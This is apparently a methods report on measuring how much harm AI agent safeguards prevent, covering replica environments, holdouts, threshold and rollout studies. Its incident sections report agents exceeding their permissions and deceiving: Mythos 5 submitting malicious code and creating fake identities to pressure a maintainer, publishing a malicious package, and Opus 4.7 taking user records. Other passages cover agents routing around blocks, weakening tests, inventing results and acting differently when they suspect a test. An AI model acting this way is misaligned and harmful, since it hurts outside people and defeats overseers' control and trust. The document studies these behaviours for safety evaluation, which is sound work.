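Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that people review a summary of the whole task more carefully than yet another command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines, so an operator shouldn't treat them as evidence that the approved actions were harmless.

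Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones. A second group set their own rules for when the agent should ask, and saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18. They approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, including 17 of 29 requests to permanently delete an old work timesheet. Yan added some participants to the second group after random assignment ended, so the difference between the groups is less certain than the high approval rates in both.

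Some users never read the approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that did not make the effects clear. For instance, it is hard to tell what `python3 setup.py` or `make clean` will do from the text of the command. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

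In a randomized trial, a saved approval of this kind would release the action without asking the user. The system therefore has to ignore saved approvals for actions in the trial and keep blocking if nobody answers. The operator should also limit how many questions each person receives and log how many they have already seen that session. Otherwise the measured gain from blocking could rise just because users had grown tired of reading prompts.

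## Running blocked actions in a replica environment

A replica environment is an isolated copy of the real one, where the operator can run any flagged action and see what damage it does. Unlike asking users about flagged actions, this gives evidence of what the refused ones would have done. It also works for irreversible actions, which a holdout must exclude. The result is only a prediction, and its accuracy depends on how closely the copy behaves like the original.

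### Two copies of the same moment

For each blocked action, the operator follows five steps.

1. At the moment of the block, save the state of every system the action could affect, along with the agent's full conversation.
2. Make two isolated copies of that state, with fake credentials in place of the real ones.
3. Run the action in the first copy and return its result to the agent as if the safeguard had approved it. In the second copy, return the usual denial.
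4. Let the agent continue in both copies until it finishes, gives up or reaches a time limit.
5. Compare each copy with the saved state and assess the damage.

The damage in the first copy estimates Y(run) and the damage in the second estimates Y(block), so the difference estimates the harm the block prevented. The operator could instead compare the first copy with the real session, in which the block stood, but that would mix the effect of the action with any distortion the replica introduces. Comparing the two copies cancels any distortion that affects both equally.

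Suppose the blocked command would delete 14 shared branches, three of which contain work that exists nowhere else. An agent may act differently each time, so the operator runs ten pairs of replicas, allowing the command in one replica of each pair and blocking it in the other. The work is lost in all ten replicas that allow the command. In the ten that block it, eight agents stop and ask the user, but two delete the same branches through a web request. The block therefore prevents the loss about eight times in ten.

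*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) uses the term "counterfactual fork" for a copy that starts from a frozen state and changes one declared factor. It cautions that a fork alone doesn't prove causation, because the study also needs repeated runs and must account for other possible explanations of the difference.

Researchers use similar forks to train coding agents. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, return to a decision the agent was uncertain about, run a different action and let the agent finish. They credit the original action with the difference between the two outcomes. The method works only if an action has the same chance of each result in the restored state as in the original, so the researchers kept only tasks that gave consistent results when rerun. An operator can't discard inconsistent cases, because they may include the most harmful actions.

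### Copying files, processes and databases

A file snapshot records what is on the disk at one moment. Containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and processes, let the operator start a copy from that snapshot without touching the original. Some tools also save running programs and their memory. A database branch is a separate version of a database that shares unchanged data with the original, so creating one doesn't require copying everything. According to *Zeta-Lite* (2026), an agent can work on a branch, inspect the result and then either merge the changes or drop them. When the branch is part of a replica, the operator should always drop the changes.

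The operator has to copy all the connected parts together. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of a Python program with an open database connection. If the operator copies only the database, the program keeps outdated information about it. If the operator copies only the program, the copy's changes still reach the shared database. Copying everything can be fast. The paper's own tool saved a copy of 1 GB of memory and files in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for a standard container tool.

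Remote services are much harder to copy. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared existing tools and found that sandbox-saving tools cover local files and processes but not the state of remote services. Their system records how to reverse each remote change, for example by keeping the original values of any database rows the agent edits. This helps a user recover from a mistake, but it doesn't make a replica safe, because the change reaches the live service before anyone reverses it.

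The usual solution is to mock the service, replacing it with a program that imitates its responses. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes simulated environments of this kind that need about a hundredth of the memory and start-up time of container-based ones, so an eight-core machine can run more than 10,000 at once. But a mock can only imitate behaviour its builders anticipated. For example, a mocked email service can record that an agent wrote to 4,000 customers, but it can't show how those customers would have responded.

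### Previewing a write or carrying it out

GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide for teams that automate repository work with agents, distinguishes two ways of testing an agent before it can change a live system. In staged mode, the agent proposes changes and people review them, but the changes are not carried out. In shadow evaluation, the agent makes its changes through the real write path, but on a disposable target outside production. GitHub considers staged mode sufficient when a team only needs to know what the agent would do, and recommends shadow evaluation when the team needs to know whether the write itself works correctly.

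Estimating prevented harm requires running the blocked action in a copy of the project. A preview would show the command `make clean`, but only running it in the copy would show that it deletes the source code. The copy also needs realistic contents, because deleting a branch in a nearly empty repository destroys nothing. GitHub advises teams to keep the shadow target thin, which makes sense for testing permissions and duplicate writes, but an operator measuring damage needs a much fuller copy.

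### AgentGuard's 600 runs

A simpler design is to run the whole task from the beginning, with and without the safeguard, in identical containers. Dai and Wang (2026) did this in *AGENTGUARD* with Claude Code, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. They derived 15 guardrails from 461 records of earlier failures, such as an agent weakening a test instead of fixing the code. They then gave the agent 100 new tasks, each with one step designed to provoke bad behaviour. The agent attempted every task three times with the guardrails and three times without, for 300 runs in each condition.

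The agent did something abnormal, such as editing files outside the task or inventing results, in 207 runs without guardrails and 80 runs with them. Fully successful runs rose from 65 to 105. Three reviewers then classified how the guardrails had affected each of the 300 guarded runs.

| Effect of the guardrails | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safety gain, no legitimate work lost | 100 |
| Safety gain, some legitimate work lost | 29 |
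| No effect | 139 |
| Legitimate work lost, no change in safety | 25 |
| Safety loss, no legitimate work lost | 6 |
| Safety loss and legitimate work lost | 1 |

The guardrails therefore produced 129 safety gains and seven safety losses, and caused the agent to leave legitimate work undone in 55 runs. Comparing only the overall totals would have missed most of this unfinished work, because the number of runs in which the agent completed all the legitimate work fell only from 147 to 126, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

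The three reviewers worked independently and then discussed any disagreements. Before discussion, their agreement on the effect categories was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But the records showed the guardrail instructions, so the reviewers could tell which runs had them. If all three expected the guardrails to help, they could have agreed closely and still been biased.

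The study also differs from a test of blocking. AgentGuard's guardrails are instructions the agent reads, and they don't stop any action. Each pair of runs starts at the beginning of the task instead of at a blocked action, so some of the differences reviewers attributed to the guardrails may be due to chance. "Abnormal" is a judgement about behaviour, not a measure of damage. Forking the run when an action is blocked would address the first two problems, since both copies would share everything up to that decision.

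Each run cost about $0.16. At that price, ten pairs of copies for each of the 4,000 flagged actions in the running example would cost about $12,800 a month. Real sessions would probably cost more because many are longer and use larger models, so an operator might test only a random sample of blocks.

### What a replica leaves out

People's reactions can determine whether an action does any harm. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise with internet access switched on. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, but a simulated one might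 have accepted the code, and a replica would then have shown damage that didn't occur.

More often, a replica will miss damage. If the replica contains a fake password, a command that would have logged in to another server and erased it will fail. The analyst should record that command's outcome as unknown, because the failure doesn't show that the command was harmless. A mocked payment service may accept a duplicate transfer without showing that the second payment would have overdrawn an account.

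An action's effects can also depend on timing. Deleting a temporary folder may be harmless at noon but ruin a backup that uses the folder at midnight. Other people also keep changing the real system while the replica stays the same. *BranchBench* (2026), which tests how well databases cope with agents creating many branches, assumes that nobody else is using the data. A replica built on the same assumption can't show a colleague basing a report on records that the agent corrupted. Some damage also takes weeks to appear, after the replica has shut down.

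### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may behave differently if it notices that its surroundings are artificial. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports that AISI ran into this problem when it replayed its own incident.

The researchers took the record of the most serious run and cut it off just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. A long-running agent periodically replaces its history with a summary, so they produced a summary at that point and edited it. Some edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access generated made-up results for its commands. Even with 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately it usually answered that the attack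 would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was left out of the replays because it suspected a simulation too often for its results to be trusted. A separate test ran eight models on 100 simulated scenarios. In 89% of its runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other six models each did so in less than 10%.

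An agent that suspects it is in a replica may be more reckless than usual if it thinks nothing is real, or more careful if it thinks someone is testing its conduct. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for the newer Opus 5.5. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation.

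An agent's suspicion that it is being tested distorts a replica of a blocked action less than a test built from scratch. The agent chose the action while working on the real system, so suspicion can only change what it does afterwards. If the agent becomes unusually careful after a denial, the copy where the action was denied will show too little damage, and the block will seem to prevent more than it does. If the agent becomes reckless and tries every other route, the block will seem to prevent less than it does.

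Resuming from a summary can also change behaviour. In September 2026, Anthropic published replays of other incidents involving its models. At many points in one record, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers saying they might jumped from near zero to about 40% after one of the automatic summaries. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A replica should therefore restore the agent's exact conversation, including the order of the latest messages.

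### Replicas that leak

A replica that can reach the outside world is more dangerous than an ordinary test environment, because the operator uses it to run actions that a safeguard has already flagged as harmful. Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

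In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it. Leaks can also go unnoticed for months, as with one incident in January that Anthropic didn't find until August.

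AISI had switched on internet access so that agents could download tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says this was standard for AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. After the incident, AISI decided to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default, and to monitor tests while they run. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

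An operator should block outside connections at the network level rather than rely on telling the agent to stay inside the replica. Before each run, the operator should test the block by trying to reach an outside address, and shut the replica down if any connection succeeds. Software built for fast copying may not block these connections. *DeltaBox* (2026), for example, can restore an agent's files and processes within milliseconds, but its copies share a network connection, and restoring a copy does not undo changes the agent made on remote services.

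Replacing credentials is just as important, because a copied password can still give access to the real system. The copied data may also include medical records or private messages, so the operator should restrict access to the replica and delete it after the assessment. These precautions make the replica less realistic, and an agent that notices a missing service or an odd security certificate may suspect that it is being tested. The operator should accept this loss of realism, since a leak could cause the harm the replica is meant to prevent.

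### Checking the replica against real releases

An operator that also runs a holdout can check its replica's accuracy against real outcomes. It saves the state before releasing each action, then runs the same action in the replica. It should record the replica's result before anyone knows the real outcome. GitHub similarly advises teams to save an agent's predictions when the agent makes them instead of reconstructing them from logs.

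Suppose the operator does this for all 265 releases in the running example. The replica shows damage for 58 of the 68 harmful releases and for 20 of the 197 harmless ones. Its sensitivity, the share of harmful actions for which it shows damage, is 58/68, or 0.85. Its specificity, the share of harmless actions for which it shows no damage, is 177/197, or 0.90.

The operator can use these figures to correct the replica's results for similar actions that stayed blocked. If h is the true share of harmful actions, the share that shows damage in the replica is

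raw rate = sensitivity × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h).

Solving for h gives

h = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If 300 of 1,000 blocked actions do damage in the replica, the raw rate is 30% and the corrected rate is about 26%. The correction uses the same formula epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

The correction is uncertain because it depends on only 265 releases. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate runs from about 20% to 33%. Getting the margin of error below about 5 percentage points would require more real releases, because running more blocked actions in the replica could not reduce it that far.

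### Weighting the comparison

The simple sensitivity of 0.85 gives every release equal weight. If the replica is more accurate in some score bands than in others, the operator has to weight the comparison, just as it weighted the harm. Suppose the replica's results divide as follows.

| Score band | Weight | Harmful releases caught | Harmless releases wrongly shown as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 32 of 40 | 16 of 160 |
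| Middle | 25 | 22 of 24 | 4 of 36 |
| High | 100 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | | 58 of 68 | 20 of 197 |

The weighted sensitivity is 1,270/1,400, or 0.91, and the specificity is still 0.90. If the operator ran all 4,000 flagged actions in the replica, and these releases were typical of their bands, about 1,530 would show damage. Correcting that count with the unweighted sensitivity and specificity gives about 1,500 harmful actions. Correcting it with the weighted values gives 1,400, which matches the holdout estimate.

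The operator can also make the holdout more precise by using the replica's results as the predictions in the doubly robust estimate. That estimate starts from 1,530, adds 130 for the harm the replica missed and subtracts 260 for its false alarms, which again gives 1,400. The standard error falls from 240 to about 76. Part of this improvement is luck, because the replica made no mistakes on the five high-band releases. A single mistake there would have raised the standard error to about 125.

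Some checks of the replica don't require releasing any blocked actions. The operator can replay ordinary sessions in the replica, using actions that the safeguard allowed, and compare the results with what actually happened. It can also compare the second copies with real blocked sessions. If 3% of the real sessions end in harm but 10% of the copies do, either the agent is behaving differently in the replica or the replica is exaggerating the damage. Passing these checks is necessary for trusting the replica but not sufficient, because allowed actions are mostly harmless and so test the replica's specificity much better than its sensitivity.

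### Applying the correction to irreversible actions

A holdout releases only reversible actions, so it can't test whether its correction also holds for irreversible ones. That assumption is more plausible for some actions than for others. Deleting a file changes the disk in the same way whether or not a backup exists, so a replica that accurately predicts the effects of deleting backed-up files should do the same for files without backups. But sending a message or publishing code does harm mainly through what other people do next, and accuracy on file deletions is not evidence that the replica can predict those reactions.

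The assumption can change the corrected rate considerably. If the replica's sensitivity for messages were 0.50 instead of 0.85, the corrected rate for a raw rate of 30% would be about 50% instead of 26%. An operator should therefore report results for irreversible actions over a range of plausible sensitivities, separately from its estimates for actions it could release.

When disasters are rare, false alarms can also far outnumber real ones. If one in 1,000 actions would be disastrous and the replica wrongly shows a disaster for 10% of the rest, then 1,000 actions would produce about 100 false alarms and at most one real one. No correction could recover the true rate from those counts. An engineer would have to examine each alarm and might find the real one, such as a command that would have erased the company's only customer database.

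## Estimating effects from threshold changes, outages and staggered rollouts

Operators can use a replica to predict what a blocked action would have done, or a holdout to observe it by letting some harm happen. They can sometimes also learn from real outcomes without deliberately releasing anything, because companies move thresholds, safeguards break, and new defaults reach some customers before others. A study that uses such a change is a quasi-experiment, because the change wasn't randomized for the study but works partly as if it had been. The study needs an extra assumption that randomization would have guaranteed and that the analyst can only partly test.

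### Comparing actions on either side of the threshold

If a safeguard blocks every action that scores 50 or more, it blocks an action that scores 50.1 but allows a nearly identical one that scores 49.9. Regression discontinuity compares outcomes just below and just above the threshold, and attributes any sudden jump to the block. It assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at that score.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used this design to measure how Facebook's moderation affected what people wrote next. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned their authors. The data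 covered 412 million public comments that US adults wrote in English between June and August 2022.

The score did not settle every case. Users could report a low-scoring comment, and other systems could spare a high-scoring one, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion without making it certain. Analysts call this a fuzzy design and correct for it with a division:

effect of deletion = jump in the outcome / jump in the share of comments deleted.

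Suppose that crossing the threshold raises the share of comments deleted from 10% to 60%, and that commenters' average number of later violations falls from 0.23 to 0.17. Each deletion then prevents an average of 0.06 / 0.50 = 0.12 later violations. This estimate applies only to comments that Facebook would delete above the threshold but keep below it.

Few comments score exactly at a threshold, so the researchers started from those within 0.05 of it and gave more weight to the closest ones. A wider window includes more comments but makes those on either side of the threshold less alike. In the table, a violation is a comment that Facebook hid or deleted.

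| Outcome after a deletion | Average just below the threshold | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later violations, threads with up to 20 comments | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
| Later comments, same threads | 27.7 | −13.2 | −21.2 to −5.1 |
| Author's violations in the next 7 days, first offense | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Author's comments in the next 7 days, first offense | 13 | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.1 |

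Over four weeks, the drop in first offenders' commenting was no longer distinguishable from zero, but they still committed about 0.19 fewer violations. In short threads, violations also fell among the other participants, which suggests that a deletion can stop a quarrel from spreading. Deletions had no clear effect in longer threads, and hiding a comment had no clear effect anywhere.

These results cover only part of the harm that moderation prevents. They exclude any harm the deleted comment would have done to its readers, and include only the later violations that Facebook's own systems caught. The study also compared deleting a comment with hiding it, because Facebook already hid comments just below the deletion threshold, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that deletion may have a larger effect than they measured.

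To check that the comments on the two sides of the threshold were comparable, they repeated the analysis on the period before each comment, when a deletion could not yet have had any effect, and found no significant jumps. They also found no bunching of scores on one side of the threshold, which would have suggested that people were adjusting their wording to escape deletion. Bunching is much more likely with agents, because an agent that rewords a denied command until it gets through will leave a cluster of actions just below the threshold. Those actions come from unusually persistent sessions. An operator can avoid this problem by using only the first action it scores in each session.

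The design's main weakness is that it covers only borderline cases. Suppose in the running example 17% of sessions end in harm when the action scores just below the threshold, and 3% when it scores just above. Each block near the threshold then prevents an average of 0.14 harms. Multiplying by all 4,000 flagged actions gives 560 prevented harms, less than half of the holdout's estimate of 1,280. The result is too low because harmful actions are much more common at high scores. Collecting more data around the threshold would not correct the error, because actions with high scores never run.

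The same design can also measure how a score affects human decisions. On Wikipedia, software flags edits whose score for likely damage passes a threshold, and Wang et al. (2022) compared how often people reverted edits just above and just below that threshold. Only Anthropic could apply this design to auto mode, probably by building a score from the probability that the classifier assigns to each possible word of its verdict. The design would be fuzzy because the classifier's second stage overturns many of the fast filter's blocks.

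### Before and after a threshold change

Moving the threshold gives information about a range of scores. If an operator raises it from 50 to 60, actions that score between 50 and 60 begin to run, and their outcomes show how harmful they are. Comparing total harm before and after the move assumes that nothing else affecting harm changed at the same time, which is often false.

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's filters would need "much higher confidence" before they took down content. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes him saying in the same announcement that Meta would act on less severe violations only after someone reported them. Meta also ended its fact-checking program in the United States and relaxed some of its content rules. If harmful posts became more common afterwards, comparing the periods before and after the announcement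 couldn't separate the effect of the higher threshold from the effects of the other changes. Recorded violations might even fall because fewer posts broke the relaxed rules.

Comparing the months before and after a threshold change can mislead even when nothing else changes, because operators tend to tighten a safeguard after a bad month. Suppose incidents average 40 a month and the operator lowers the threshold after a month with 60. The next month will probably be closer to 40 even if the new threshold does nothing, so it would appear to have prevented about 20 incidents. Counts from the previous year would show that 60 was unusual.

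Actions unaffected by the change can serve as a check. When the threshold rises from 50 to 60, actions scoring below 50 run both before and after. If they also become more harmful, something other than the threshold has changed, such as the agent or the work people give it.

### When the safeguard breaks

Some safeguards fail open, meaning they let everything through when they stop working. Such an outage resembles a holdout that releases every flagged action for a few hours, but it is informative only if those hours were otherwise ordinary. Other safeguards fail closed and block everything, so their outages can show the harm of stopping legitimate work but not what flagged actions would have done.

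Cloudflare, which filters malicious traffic for about a fifth of all websites, had a long outage on November 18, 2025. A configuration file for its bot detector doubled in size and exceeded a fixed limit, which crashed the software that carries customers' traffic. Its chief executive explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) that the failure mostly stopped traffic, and visitors to many sites got an error page. On an older version of the software, every request received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots also blocked real people. Email filtering came closest to failing open, because it lost a source of data and detected spam less accurately, though Prince reports no critical effect on customers.

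Some site owners then removed Cloudflare's protection by routing traffic around it. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security (2025) that several prominent sites did this for about eight hours. One company he was working with saw a huge increase in log entries, and a day later it was still trying to work out which were attacks.

Companies learned from the outage mainly where to look for weaknesses. Turner suggested that because Cloudflare had always stopped SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands through a web form, some developers had neglected their own defences against it. He advised every company that had bypassed the filter to check whether an intruder was still inside. Nobody in the account could estimate how much harm Cloudflare normally prevents, because that would have required knowing which requests it would have blocked and what each one did.

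Attackers' reactions make such an estimate even harder. Turner expected criminals who had been watching a shop to notice from public address records that it had left Cloudflare, and to launch new attacks while they could. Traffic in those hours would then be more hostile than usual, and an analyst would overestimate what the filter prevents on a normal day. A short outage that nobody notices can have the opposite bias, because attackers who gave up on a well-protected site don't have time to return. The sites that bypassed the filter also weren't typical. Many others wanted to leave but couldn't, because they had no access to Cloudflare's control panel or also relied on Cloudflare for their address records.

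Attackers have less reason to react to a failure that is less noticeable. For about six months until March 2022, a bug at Facebook interfered with the system that limits how many people see misinformation and violent posts. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, reports that views of such content rose by as much as 30%, according to an internal document that The Verge obtained. The 30% was a peak, but if the increase had been constant at that level, the system would normally prevent 0.30 / 1.30, or 23%, of the views these posts would otherwise get. According to Search Engine Land, Meta told reporters that the system had misbehaved on five occasions and that the increases were small and temporary.

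Carpenter points out that the public never learned how many posts were involved or how many extra views they received. Meta told Silicon Republic that its other protections, such as fact-checking labels and removals, had kept working. Even exact figures would therefore measure only what demotion added to those protections, as in Deliveroo's tests of overlapping rules.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's auto mode denies an action if the classifier gives no verdict, so a classifier outage doesn't show what flagged actions would do if they ran. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off remotely, and new sessions then start in Manual mode, which asks the user for approval. Comparing sessions that began shortly before and after such a switch would measure the effect of auto mode relative to user approval.

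Claude Code lets users add their own checks, called hooks. In October 2026, Anthropic fixed a fault that made some hooks written as plain instructions fail open, allowing commands they should have blocked. A company with such hooks could run the corrected check on its old logs, list the commands that should not have run, and inspect what they did.

Short outages provide little data. At 4,000 flagged actions a month, a six-hour failure would let about 33 through, of which about 12 would be harmful. It would also let through the wire transfers and bulk deletions that a holdout excludes, so an operator should study outages that happen but never cause one to collect data.

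### Rolling out a safeguard in stages

When one group of customers gets a safeguard before another, the later group can provide an estimate of what would have happened without it. A difference-in-differences estimate takes the early group's change in an outcome, such as incidents per 100,000 sessions, and subtracts the late group's change between the same two periods. The late group doesn't yet have the safeguard in either period.

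| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30 | 18 | −12 |
| Late | 28 | 26 | −2 |
| Early minus late | | | −10 |

Incidents fell by 12 per 100,000 sessions in the early group, but 2 of those probably reflect something that affected everyone, such as a better model, so the estimated effect of the rollout is 10 fewer incidents.

A rollout often changes only a default. Some people already used the safeguard, and others refuse it. If the rollout raised use of the safeguard by 50 percentage points, only half of the sessions changed mode, and the effect on those sessions is 10 / 0.50, or about 20 fewer incidents per 100,000. This calculation, like the one in the fuzzy design, assumes that the new default affects incidents only by changing the mode. The assumption fails if, for instance, the new default also prompts people who keep their old settings to be more careful.

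The estimate is imprecise because incidents are rare. With a million sessions in each group and period, the four rates would come from 300, 180, 280 and 260 incidents. If incidents are independent, the standard error is √1,020, or about 32 incidents per million sessions, so the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 4 to 16 fewer incidents per 100,000 sessions. With 100,000 sessions in each group and period, the interval runs from 30 fewer to 10 more.

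The design assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the rollout, incidents in both groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups can start at different levels, as they do here, but the assumption fails if they were already changing at different rates. If incidents in the early group had been falling by 5 per period and those in the late group by 2, then 3 of the 10 might have disappeared anyway. Analysts therefore compare the groups' trends over several earlier periods. Similar past trends make the assumption more believable but can't prove it, because the groups may diverge when the rollout happens for some other reason.

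### When the effect grows over time

Once the late group gets the safeguard too, analysts often put all the periods into one regression with a separate baseline for each group and each period. *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) shows that this regression averages every possible comparison of two groups, including some that use a group that already has the safeguard as the control. Those comparisons are biased if the safeguard's effect on that group is still changing.

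Suppose that each of the two groups would have 30 incidents per period without the safeguard, and that the safeguard prevents 4 incidents in a group's first period of use and 10 in its second, perhaps because the vendor keeps improving it.

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (starts in period 2) | 30 | 26 | 20 |
| Late (starts in period 3) | 30 | 30 | 26 |

From period 1 to period 2, incidents fall by 4 in the early group and don't change in the late group, so the comparison correctly estimates 4 fewer incidents. From period 2 to period 3, incidents fall by 4 in the late group but by 6 in the early group. Using the early group as the control therefore makes the safeguard appear to cause 2 extra incidents. The regression weights the two comparisons equally and estimates only 1 fewer incident, although the safeguard always prevented at least 4.

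Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna proposed a remedy in *Difference-in-Differences with multiple time periods* (2021). They estimate a separate effect for each group in each period, using only groups that don't yet have the treatment as controls, and then average the results with weights the analyst chooses. In the example, their method gives an estimate of 4 fewer for the early group in period 2. It gives no estimate for period 3 because every group has the safeguard by then.

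### The rollout of auto mode

Anthropic made auto mode the default at different times for different customers, so an analyst with its records could use this design.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Classifier charges end for Claude Code on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans |
| August 14 | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| September 19 | Charges end for Enterprise, the API and cloud providers |
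| Between September 19 and October 3 | Auto mode becomes the default on every plan |
| Late October | Planned default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |

The fourth date is an inference from version numbers. The wider default arrived with version 2.1.283. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, an online note, dates version 2.1.278 to September 19, and Anthropic was already reverting part of version 2.1.288 on October 3, so version 2.1.283 probably came out between those dates. Enterprise and API customers could therefore serve as the late group for five to seven weeks.

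Uptake was partial. According to a release note from Anthropic (2026), people who had chosen a default mode kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch, and defaults set by an organization didn't change. Before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and many probably still did afterward. Most sessions that changed mode would have moved from manual approval to auto mode. The estimate would therefore measure how much more harm auto mode prevents than manual approval does, which is only part of the total harm it prevents.

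Parallel trends would be hard to defend because individual subscribers and large companies do different work, and companies may install new versions more slowly. Enterprise customers could also turn on auto mode themselves after reading the August announcement, so the analyst would need to know how much its use rose in both groups.

Sessions may also change in ways that affect the incident rate. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more proposed code changes, and that sessions can run longer without interruption. If each session contained 25% more actions and each action was 20% less likely to do harm, incidents per session would not change. An analyst should report incidents per action as well as per session.

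Other changes to Claude Code complicate the end of the period. Version 2.1.281 added a message telling the agent that a denial covers the outcome it was pursuing, not only the exact command. Anthropic withdrew the message on October 7, the same day it introduced a new default for its smallest model. The message could affect how often an agent tries another route after a block. It reached only sessions with a classifier, which were more common in the early group, so subtracting the late group's change wouldn't remove its effect. An analyst could avoid this problem by stopping at September 19, but would then have only five weeks of data.

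After the wider rollout, the main remaining comparison group is organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Their sessions still start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. But organizations that handle medical records probably supervise their agents more closely than most, and their incident rates may follow a different trend.

### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

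Anthropic's published evidence from real use is a comparison of flagged sessions from May and June, before the August rollout. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, and the gap persisted at every level of severity. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data, and a model graded them.

Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed before the classifier blocked anything. People who turned on a new safety feature early might have been more experienced or had better backups. They might also have used auto mode for routine work and approved actions by hand when changing a production system. In that case, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if the two modes were equally safe.

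Grading only flagged sessions creates a separate problem, because the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode had a million sessions, and 63 flagged sessions in each contained serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the amount of harm was the same. The pipeline might flag more harmless sessions in auto mode because those sessions run longer and contain more commands. It could also flag fewer, and then auto mode's real advantage would be larger than the percentages show.

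Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions. If each group had 1,000 sessions, the 3.9 percentage point difference would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points and would be very unlikely to result from chance. With 100 in each, the margin would be about 5.6 points, which is larger than the difference itself. The direction of the result is plausible, especially since auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did in the tester study. But the figures aren't enough to conclude that auto mode cut serious harm by more than half.

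Grading a random sample of all sessions would solve the flagging problem, but users would still have chosen their own mode. The one-time offer to switch could have helped with both problems. If Anthropic had shown it to a random half of the eligible users first, it could have compared harm between the two halves, whatever mode people then used. Dividing that difference by the difference in auto mode use would give the effect on people who switched because of the offer. Nobody would have lost a safeguard they had chosen, and the result wouldn't depend on the parallel trends assumption.

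### Predicting blocked outcomes from similar allowed cases

An operator with no useful change to study can try to predict what blocked actions would have done. Tocker does this for payments with a method he calls a virtual control group. The analyst uses the allowed payments to fit a standard statistical model that predicts fraud from a payment's characteristics, then applies it to every payment, including the blocked ones. The analyst matches each blocked payment with the ten allowed payments closest to it in predicted risk. The share of fraud among all these matches is the estimated fraud rate for the blocked group. The estimate is available as soon as the outcomes of the allowed payments are known, and the method lets no extra fraud through.

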